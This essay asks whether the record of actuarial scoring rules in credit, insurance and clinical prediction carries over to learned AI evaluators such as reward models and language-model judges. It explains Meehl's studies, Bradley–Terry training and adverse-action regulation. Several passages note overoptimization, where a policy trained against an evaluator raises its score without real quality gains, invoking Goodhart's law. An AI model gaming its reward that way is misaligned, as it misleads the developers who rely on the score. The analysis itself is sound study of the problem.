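# Where the actuarial precedent breaks down for learned AI evaluators

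## Scoring rules and learned evaluators: what is being compared

An actuarial rule is a fixed procedure that turns specified facts about a case into a score, using weights based on the outcomes of earlier cases. Lenders use such rules to decide on loans, insurers to set premiums, and clinicians to estimate how likely a patient is to relapse or die. Before these rules existed, a person judged each case. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked in a 1954 book which method predicts better, and in most studies since then, the formula has predicted as well as or better than human judgment.

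Developers of AI systems have since also automated judgments about which of two pieces of writing is better. They use neural networks to grade answers, summaries, essays and computer code, partly to find out how good a system is and partly to train it. Some of these networks are reward models, which developers train on the preferences of people or another AI to give any response a numerical score. Others are language-model judges, which are ordinary language models prompted or trained to grade or compare responses. The term *learned evaluator* covers both. Lenders, insurers and clinicians know a good deal about when scoring rules work and when they go wrong. Whether that knowledge applies to learned evaluators depends partly on how similar they are to scoring rules.

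### What makes a rule actuarial

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave the usual definition of actuarial judgment in a 1989 article, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. The procedure must be automatic, so that once someone has supplied the facts, the conclusion follows with no further human judgment. The conclusion must also rest on empirically established relations between those facts and the event of interest.

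Many procedures meet only one of the two conditions. A physician who knows the relapse statistics but adjusts them for each patient relies on established relations without applying them automatically. The reverse case is a tax credit, the example used in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025). A computer can decide who qualifies by comparing income and expenses with a threshold, but nobody estimated the threshold from what happened to earlier taxpayers. Recht, following Meehl, calls this a mechanical rule and reserves "actuarial" for mechanical rules that draw on rates of past occurrence.

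The simplest actuarial rule is the scorecard, which awards points, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. Consider a lender that scores four facts from a credit card application. The facts are typical, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the manual for examiners at the FDIC, an American bank regulator, but the points below are made up.

| Fact on the application | Answer and points |
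|---|---|
| Time in current job | under 2 years: 5; 2 to 5 years: 15; over 5 years: 25 |
| Time at current address | under 2 years: 5; 2 years or more: 15 |
| Housing | rents: 10; owns: 25 |
| Annual income | under $30,000: 10; $30,000 to $60,000: 20; over $60,000: 35 |

The cutoff is 60, and the lender accepts anyone at or above it. An applicant with seven years in the job, one year at the address, a rented flat and an income of $48,000 gets 25 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 60 points and is accepted. A second applicant, who differs only in having held the job for three years, gets 50 points and is declined. If the second applicant owned a home, the total would be 65. A high score in one row can thus make up for a low score in another, but loan officers do not always allow this. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes officers who set separate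 requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and reject an application at the first one it fails.

With invented points, this scorecard is automatic but not yet actuarial. To make it actuarial, the lender has to base the points on old accounts. It sorts them into good and bad, where "bad" might mean ninety days of missed payments or a write-off, and looks for facts on the original applications that separated the two groups. According to the FDIC, a normal sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The lender then runs a logistic regression, a statistical method that finds a weight for each fact so that the total best tracks the logarithm of the odds, here the ratio of good accounts to bad. The lender starts with hundreds of candidate facts and, according to the Federal Reserve Board, usually keeps eight to fifteen.

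Because the points track the logarithm of the odds, equal steps in points multiply the odds by the same factor. Suppose that old accounts scoring 60 points included fifteen good ones for every bad one, and that each further 20 points doubles the ratio. Then the ratio is thirty to one at 80 points and a little under eleven to one at 50, so the declined applicant would very probably have paid. The cutoff marks the rate of loss the lender will accept in exchange for more customers, and a lender willing to take more risk would set it lower.

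### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model also turns a case into a number, but the case is a piece of text and the record consists of people's choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about forty contractors as labelers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

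The team started from a language model that could already write, removed the final layer (the part that picks the next word) and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Newer recipes are much the same. Nvidia's report *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model made by adding a "linear predictor" to a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The predictor multiplies each number in the network's final layer by a weight and adds up the results, as a scorecard does with its points. But a scorecard starts from entries such as "rents" or "seven years in the job", while the predictor starts from thousands of unnamed quantities that the network has computed from the text.

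What connects the scores to the labelers' choices is a formula from 1952 that carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.6, the difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability that a labeler prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.33), or 75%. If the scores were equal, it would be 50%.

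Training consists of making such predictions for pairs that a labeler has already judged, and correcting the network after each batch. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the labeler chose A and 1.39 if the labeler chose B. Each correction raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the loser. That probability is 0.25 if A won and 0.75 if B won, so the correction is three times as strong for B, the less expected choice.

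Only the difference between two rewards matters here. Scores of 101.7 and 100.6 would give the same 75%, so a reward of 1.7 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, at the average score of answers their labelers had written. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, so the lender and the AI developer use the same statistical tool. In the scorecard above, an extra 20 points doubled the odds that an account was good. In a reward model, raising a response's reward by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) doubles the odds that a labeler prefers it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the Bradley–Terry model as the most common basis for reward models.

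### How a language model becomes a judge

A language-model judge needs no special training, although developers sometimes give it some. Someone writes a template of instructions with blanks, a program fills in a user's question and a response, and the model generates a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses templates with instructions to act as an impartial judge, explain the assessment, and only then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can read. One version also includes a reference answer, with instructions to compare the response with it and correct any mistakes before rating.

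Other templates put two responses side by side. The one in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) has the model score each response from 1 to 9. It lists factors including helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, with instructions not to be swayed by the length of the responses or their order. It doesn't weight the factors, so how much accuracy counts relative to creativity is left to the model.

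A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights, that the evaluator has to apply. For a question about treating a minor burn, a rubric might award 4 points if the response recommends cooling the burn under running water, 3 if it warns against ice, and 3 if it explains when to see a doctor. The evaluator marks each criterion as met or not, and a program adds the points. A response that meets the first and third criteria but omits the warning about ice gets 7 out of 10. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes rubric scoring as a popular alternative to a single general preference, and notes that Google used it alongside learned reward models in training Gemini 2.5.

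A rubric looks much like a scorecard but differs in two ways. A lender reads "rents" off a form, whereas a person or a model must interpret a paragraph to decide whether it "explains when to see a doctor". The rubric's weights also usually express its writer's opinion of what matters. By Dawes, Faust and Meehl's definition, this makes the rubric closer to the tax credit than to the credit score, unless someone tests the weights against a record.

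### How a score trains a policy

Either kind of evaluator can be used to measure how good a system is or to train it. The model being trained is called the *policy*. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example, in which the evaluator scores responses from 0 to 9 under rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

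1. The policy receives a prompt and generates eight different responses to it.
2. The evaluator scores each of the eight.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less probable.
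5. The cycle starts again with new prompts, for up to 1,200 rounds of adjustment.

If the eight scores are 7, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the best response gets +1.79, the worst gets −1.79, and the four that scored 5 get 0. Whole-number scores often tie like this. Liu and colleagues get finer scores by weighting each possible score by the probability the judge gives it, instead of taking the most likely one. If the judge gives a 60% chance to a 7 and a 40% chance to an 8, the score is 7.4.

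Ouyang and colleagues used an older algorithm for the same purpose, with the reward model as the source of the scores. They also penalized the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, to limit overoptimization, which means training on a score past the point where real quality stops rising or starts to fall. Their method allowed for repeated rounds of collecting new human comparisons on the latest policy and then training a new reward model, but in practice most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained this way.

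The same evaluator can do both jobs. Gehrmann argues that reward models and the automatic metrics researchers use to monitor systems, including language-model judges, perform the same task because both score the quality of generated text. Gehrmann also argues that the two research communities have nonetheless worked largely apart. Their vocabulary overlaps, and Liu and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for both reward models and prompted judges.

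### Why people compare them, and what is in doubt

The comparison is attractive because scoring rules and learned evaluators both replace case-by-case human judgment with a cheap, repeatable procedure. The Federal Reserve Board observes that a credit-scoring system is expensive to develop but costs hardly more to run on a few million applications than on a few hundred. It also notes that the system treats the same information the same way every time, while loan officers with different experience weigh it differently. AI developers have similar reasons for using learned evaluators, since no team of forty contractors could read eight responses to every prompt through hundreds of rounds of training. Recht goes further and treats the two as one tradition, arguing that the statistical prediction Meehl wrote about is what people called machine learning a decade ago and call AI today.

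Learned evaluators can require a lot of computing, and their scores can vary. Liu and colleagues found that a judge that reasons at length before scoring takes at least as much computing as the policy it grades, and they set aside as many machines for the judges as for training. They also sampled the judges' words with some randomness, so the same response could get a different score on a second reading, which never happens with a scorecard. These problems depend on how much computing is available and which settings are used. Four other differences look more serious, and evidence could resolve each one.

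A declined credit applicant can find the row of the scorecard where they lost ten points. A reward model has billions of parameters instead of four rows, which makes it harder to tell what it rewards. A judge's template may be easy to read but still not accurately describe what drives the ratings. A rubric might make a learned evaluator as transparent as the scorecard, or might only appear to.

Open-ended text is another difficulty. Meehl's claim covered problems with a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. As Recht points out, Meehl thought the clinician indispensable for open-ended questions. Lenders drew a similar line. The Federal Reserve Board called human judgment the only practical approach for multimillion-dollar business loans, whose terms tend to be unique. Language models can now process material that no machine could handle in Meehl's day, so the line may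 have moved, but it is unclear whether the old findings hold for that material.

Learned evaluators also differ from credit models in the record they learn from. A credit model predicts a later event, so the lender can usually tell within 18 to 24 months whether the prediction was right. A reward model predicts a label, which is the opinion a person or another model gave about a response. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, labelers work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The labelers Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Averaging over many labelers will remove some of that disagreement, but it won't remove mistakes that most of them make in the same direction. Some of a learned evaluator's apparent accuracy may therefore be agreement with people who are mistaken.

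The last difference is that a learned evaluator's score can be used in training. A credit applicant who learns how the scorecard works might wait another year before changing jobs, but training repeatedly adjusts a policy to raise its score, which a lender does not do to an applicant. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and advises against using one evaluator as both measure and training target. The problem has precedents, since people have also targeted credit scores, insurance ratings and examination marks. It is still an open question whether the pressure of training is similar to the pressure in those cases, or so strong that a developer can no longer infer much about the next round from an evaluator's record of good predictions.

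## Studies comparing formulas with expert judgment

People trust scoring rules largely because of studies in which researchers gave a formula and an expert the same cases and counted how often each was right. For a fair comparison, Meehl required the expert and the formula to work from the same facts, so that the study tests how well each combines information. He also required researchers to test the formula on new cases, which statisticians call cross-validation, because weights fitted to one sample partly fit chance patterns in that sample and will predict it better than others.

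Researchers have kept to the second condition better than the first. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, note that the expert often had facts the formula lacked, and that they knew of no study where the formula had facts the expert lacked. When the expert has extra facts, a win for the formula is more convincing, but a win for the expert is hard to interpret because those facts may explain it.

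### Goldberg's personality profiles

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg ran the best-known comparison in the 1960s, using data that Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The data covered 861 psychiatric patients who had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gave each patient eleven scores. The hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (disturbed but in touch with it). Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate how psychotic each patient was from the scores alone. He chose this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, which a simple sum would miss.

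Goldberg's rule adds a patient's scores on the lie, paranoia and schizophrenia scales, subtracts the scores on the hysteria and psychasthenia scales (psychasthenia is an old word for obsessive anxiety), and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. For example, a patient who scores 50, 65 and 70 on the first three scales and 60 and 75 on the other two gets 185 − 135 = 50, so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic.

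According to the 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, the rule was right for 70% of patients, the average psychologist for 62% and the best psychologist for 67%. About 47% of the patients were psychotic, so calling every patient neurotic would have been right for about 53%. The average psychologist did nine points better than that, and the rule did seventeen points better. Researchers then gave judges extra training, but even after 4,000 practice judgments none of them matched the rule.

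### The wider record

Other studies found larger gaps. Dana Leli and Susan Filskov tested a formula for detecting progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. It classified 83% of new cases correctly, while groups of clinicians with the same data classified between 58% and 63% correctly. In a study that Dawes and colleagues describe, loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a statistical formula was right 82% of the time.

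Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, tested experts' observations separately from their overall judgments. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides, rated each on nine features they considered relevant, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings did predict survival, though modestly. The pathologists had evidently seen useful information in the slides but could not combine it well.

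A formula can work even when its inputs are subjective impressions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff rated patients on thirty items, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character, and its developer chose the weights by judgment. Of the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale had correctly predicted the outcome for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%.

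William Grove and colleagues published a full meta-analysis of 136 such studies in 2000. They treated a difference in accuracy as large enough to matter in practice if it was equivalent to at least 60% correct against 50%. Grove and Meehl report that formulas did better by that margin in 64 studies and experts in 8, while the other 64 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a 13% advantage for formulas. Recht reports that 52% of its 48 comparisons favored statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favored clinicians.

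The formulas' usual advantage over experts is modest, and almost half the studies in the larger collection show no practical difference. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favor because formulas generally cost less. They also found that neither the experts' experience nor their years of training made much difference.

The eight wins for experts do not cluster in any profession or kind of problem. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the additional information that experts usually had. Dawes and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where a specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than doctors did. That supports their suggestion that a formula missing a fact can be fixed by adding it, although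 one example can't show that this always works.

### Why formulas win

Formulas tend to predict more accurately than experts partly because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same profile on two different days may rate it differently because of tiredness, boredom or the cases that came just before. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient, so they make the ratings less accurate. A formula avoids this source of error because it gives the same profile the same rating every time.

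Psychologists measure how much this matters with the lens model, which treats the judge and the world as two ways of weighting the same facts. Fit one weighted sum of the facts to the judge's ratings and call it S. Fit another to the true outcomes and call it B, for best. If every quantity is rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then

judgment = Rs × S + remainder

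outcome = Re × B + remainder

Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own weighted sum, so it measures how consistent the judge is. Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from these facts. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

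The judge's accuracy is the correlation between judgment and outcome, which for rescaled quantities is the average of their product. Multiplying the two lines gives Rs × Re times the average of S × B, plus terms that involve the remainders. The average of S × B is the correlation between the two weighted sums, called G, and it measures how closely the judge's weighting agrees with the best one. The terms that pair a remainder with a weighted sum average zero, because fitting a weighted sum leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the facts. If the two remainders are also unrelated to each other, what is left is

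accuracy = G × Re × Rs

If G is 0.8, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.7, the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. S, the formula fitted to the judge's own ratings, applies the judge's weights consistently, so replacing the judge with S raises Rs to 1 and accuracy to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This improvement requires no data on outcomes. The best formula, which does require them, also has G equal to 1 and reaches an accuracy of 0.60.

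*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared the same 29 psychologists with models of their own judgments. For the typical judge, G was 0.68, Re 0.46 and Rs 0.77, which multiply to 0.24. The judge's actual accuracy was 0.28. It was higher because the two remainders were slightly correlated, so the psychologists did see a little that no weighted sum captured. But their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this raised it, and the typical model's accuracy was 0.31. The model was more accurate than the person for 25 of the 29. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

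Later reviews found an effect in the same direction, but it appears smaller for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged results from 259 experimental settings and found an accuracy of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of those judges. The best weighted sum would have reached 0.79. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. The model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

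Replacing a judge with a model of the judge does not change G. In the worked example, the remaining gap between 0.48 and 0.60 comes entirely from wrong weights, which the model applies with perfect consistency. Einhorn's study of pathologists is a real example. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that modeling the pathologists' overall ratings changed accuracy by −0.01, whereas a formula fitted to survival showed that the nine features had some predictive value.

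Averaging several judges has a similar limitation. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35. A model of that average did no better, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The five-scale rule reached 0.44. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of their judgments will contain it too. The warning also applies to a reward model, since its developers fit it to labels.

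### How little the weights matter

Robyn Dawes at first thought that a model of a judge works because it distills the judge's expertise. An experiment reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) changed his mind. For each of several prediction tasks, an assistant built 10,000 formulas with random weights. The only constraint was that each fact had to count in the right direction. For example, better test scores could never lower a student's predicted grades. Dawes also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the correct answers.

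| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
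| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights were at least as accurate as the human judges in every row, and they beat the models of the judges in three of the five rows. Equal weights were more accurate than random weights.

Weighted sums with the right signs tend to give similar predictions. Dawes imagines four unrelated facts, two that raise the prediction and two that lower it, with correct weights of 2, 1, −2 and −1. Reversing the emphasis within each pair, with weights of 1, 2, −1 and −2, still produces predictions that correlate 0.80 with the correct ones. Equal weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 would raise the correlation to 0.95. The agreement is usually closer when the favorable facts tend to occur together, as good grades and good test scores do.

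This makes a high G less impressive than it looks. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average of 0.81, but a judge can score that high by knowing which facts are good signs and which are bad, even with little idea of their relative importance. Dawes concludes that experts should choose the facts and let a formula combine them. In a better-known paper from 1979, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he named such formulas "improper" because their weights are not the ones that best predict the outcome.

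Fitted weights can predict better than equal weights when there are enough cases to estimate them. Equal weights did better on the graduate students, where the samples held around a hundred cases, too few to estimate ten weights reliably. With 861 psychiatric patients, fitted weights scored 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. Grove and Meehl also found that weighted formulas did best across their 136 studies and that simple sums of raw scores did less well, perhaps partly because raw scores come in different units. A lender with thousands of old accounts therefore has good reason to fit the weights, though a small clinic may not.

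### Overrides and the broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl accepted this but added that we can still count how often a clinician is right when claiming that a case is special. If the clinician has been right less often than the table in such cases, we should ignore the claim.

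When there are only two possible answers and an expert disagrees with a formula, exactly one of them is right. Overriding the formula therefore improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the overridden cases. If the formula is right 70% of the time, the expert is right 62% of the time, and they disagree on 30% of cases, then the formula is right in 19 of every 30 disagreements and the expert in 11. An expert who overrode the formula at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 70% to 62%. To improve on the formula, the expert would have to override it selectively, with most of the overrides falling among the 11.

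The few experiments on this suggest that people are bad at choosing when to depart from a rule. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for the personality profiles and let them depart from it, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen ran a similar test in which people had to say which of several baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award. They told participants, correctly, that the winner was the player whose team finished highest in 70% of cases. Following this rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than that, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often.

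A test in a real admissions process had the same result. The psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to screen out graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. Dawes told colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only the applicants who passed, then secretly included some who had failed but seemed to have other strengths. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a real chance of admission. For each applicant below the cutoff with some special strength, another above it had a comparable one. The test showed that the committee would not have made exceptions for these applicants, but it did not measure whether they would have done well.

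These experiments do not settle the broken-leg question, because most of them had everyone work from a fixed sheet of facts, and a broken leg is a fact missing from the sheet. Dawes and colleagues say that whatever judges add beyond a weighted sum is unrelated to accuracy, but Karelaia and Hogarth's figures are less one-sided. The correlation between what weighted sums left unexplained in the judgments and in the outcomes averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the facts, and 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the facts themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information the investigators had left out. For much the same reason, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch recommended a mixture of "50% model and 50% manager" in business forecasting.

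Blattberg and Hoch's mixture is itself a fixed formula, so it doesn't let a manager decide when to ignore the model. Dawes and colleagues would go further and include the expert's observation as another variable in the formula, even one as subjective as liking or disliking an applicant. This works only for observations that recur often enough to estimate a weight. For a rare event, such as a broken leg, a person's common sense is still the better guide.

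### How far the result extends

Recht argues that the way Meehl sets up the problem makes the formula win almost by definition. If ten patients have identical records and seven of them relapse, anyone working from the record alone must give all ten the same forecast. Suppose each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, with a relapse counted as 1 and no relapse as 0. A forecast of 0.7 then has an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.25. The best possible forecast is 0.7, the relapse rate. Choosing to judge forecasts by their average score therefore already commits the evaluator to a method based on past rates.

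The argument is sound, but it proves less than the studies found. It shows that some formula must be unbeatable if the future resembles the past, but not that a formula somebody actually has, built from a modest sample or with random weights, will beat experienced professionals. Recht also points out that rules lose accuracy as populations change, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Dawes and colleagues answer correctly that a formula is easy to update, but someone still has to update it.

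Critics have also objected to what the studies measure. In medical diagnosis, a doctor who sends patients home only when disease is very unlikely will miss fewer cases than a rule that sends them home more readily, but will also treat more healthy people. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to where each sets that threshold. Whether the doctor or the rule is better then depends on how bad each kind of error is, which a count of correct answers does not reflect.

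Experiments on "fast and frugal heuristics" seem to conflict with these findings, because they suggest that people judge very well with simple rules of thumb when problems come in a natural form. The statistician Cosma Shalizi discusses the conflict in an online notebook, *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004). He suggests that the comparisons with formulas may put experts in unnatural conditions, or that clinical work may lack whatever makes rules of thumb succeed elsewhere. He could not decide between these explanations, and the studies described here don't show which is right.

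A more basic difficulty is that a comparison requires known outcomes, and decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers' ratings of the prisoners barely correlated with what happened in the year after release (at most 0.06), while a formula using three facts from the record had a correlation of 0.22. But the board had followed the interviewers' recommendations in all but one case, so nobody could observe how the prisoners denied parole would have behaved if released. The interviewers might have been good at identifying the worst risks. Since the board released 85% of the prisoners, that possibility can probably explain only part of the result.

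Sometimes the outcome used to check a prediction is itself an opinion. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude studies that lacked data on what the judges were trying to predict, and Kaufmann and Wittmann include a study in which the correct answer about the severity of heart failure was a single physician's judgment. Goldberg also used diagnoses rather than outcomes in the strict sense. Clinicians had made those diagnoses with more information than a questionnaire provides, but they could still have been wrong, and a rule that agrees with them 70% of the time would repeat some of their errors.

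The design also requires a fixed set of facts chosen before the comparison begins, such as eleven scale scores or three items from a prison record. An essay does not meet this requirement, because two readers may disagree about which of its features are relevant, and no later event shows which of them graded it correctly.

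## How credit and insurance scores are checked, explained and regulated

A study comparing a formula with experts ends once the results are in, but a lender that adopts the formula uses it for years, on applicants who may differ from the earlier ones, and must answer to regulators and to the people it refuses. American law covers how lenders build and recheck certain credit scores and what they must tell refused applicants. Insurers must justify many of their prices to state officials. People who cite credit and insurance as precedents for automated judgment rely on these checks as well as on the formulas.

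### Regulation B's four conditions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. Regulation B, which implements the act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system" as one that meets four conditions on its data, purpose, validation and upkeep (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

The data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period. This excludes scorecards whose points someone chose by judgment. It also excludes old data, though the regulation doesn't set a limit in years.

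The developer must have built the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, which include limiting bad debts and operating expenses. The lender uses its own business judgment to decide how to pursue those interests.

The developer must also follow accepted statistical principles in building the system and in validating it, which means checking that it predicts. The regulation does not specify a particular test, but one accepted principle is Meehl's requirement that researchers try a formula on new cases.

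After that, the lender must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it when it stops predicting well. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* sets no timetable but suggests two checks. A lender can calculate the share of late payers in each score range, or compare recent applicants with the population on which it validated the system. Suppose one account in 31 with a score of 80 went bad when the lender built its scorecard, and one in 16 does now. The score then understates the risk, even if high scorers still repay more reliably than low scorers.

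A lender may buy a scoring system or build one from the pooled records of several lenders, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. A system that fails this test loses its legal status for that lender, even if it works well for other lenders. AI developers often use one another's reward models and judges, and an evaluator that works on responses from one developer's models may likewise fail on responses from another's.

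A lender may still use a system that fails Regulation B's definition, but the regulation classes it as "judgmental", along with a loan officer's opinion, and limits how it can use age. A system that meets the definition can award points for age directly, provided that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as the most favored younger group. A judgmental system can consider age only as it bears on something else, such as whether a borrower will retire before the loan is paid off. Regulation B therefore doesn't require credit scores to be actuarial in Meehl's sense, but it gives lenders a modest incentive to make them so.

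### Reasons for a refusal

The duty to give reasons is broader, since it applies to loan officers and scoring systems alike. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. According to the rule's text, as quoted by a contributor to the compliance forum BankersOnline, the lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

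According to the CFPB, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must describe factors it actually scored, and it can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the letter must include it. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Its sample letter gives four: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report.

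The commentary describes two ways to pick reasons from a scorecard. Both subtract the applicant's points for each fact from the average for that fact and report the largest shortfalls. One method averages over applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff, and the other over all applicants. The table applies both methods, with made-up averages, to the applicant from the opening example, who scored 50 points against a cutoff of 60.

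| Fact | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 15 | 19 | 4 | 17 | 2 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Housing | 10 | 13 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Annual income | 20 | 17 | −3 | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 11 | 72 | 22 |

Compared with people who barely passed, this applicant's main problem is a short time at the current address, followed by a short time in the job. Compared with all applicants, the main problem is renting, followed by the short time at the address. Both answers are accurate, and the CFPB accepts both methods. The accepted applicant in the same example had the same address history, home and income, so comparing just those two people would attribute the whole difference to the job. Even with a scorecard, which is about as easy to read as a scoring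 rule can be, the reason for a refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Anyone explaining a learned evaluator's score would also have to choose a comparison, and would face the harder problem of interpreting the network.

Many lenders combine a score with a person's judgment. When they refuse an applicant, the reasons they give must come from the stage the applicant failed. If a loan officer refuses someone who passed the scoring stage, the refusal letter must list what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a gray band and the officer then refuses, the letter must give reasons from both stages. These rules prevent a lender from citing scoring reasons for a decision that a person made on other grounds. A separate law applies when a lender used a credit score in the refusal. Besides giving its own reasons, the lender must disclose the score and up to four factors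 that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In the circular *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender must give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions even if its model is too complex for it to explain. The circular only interpreted a regulation that applies to every method of evaluating credit, so the duty remained when the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column for mortgage lenders, reports a new circular with the same message in May 2026.

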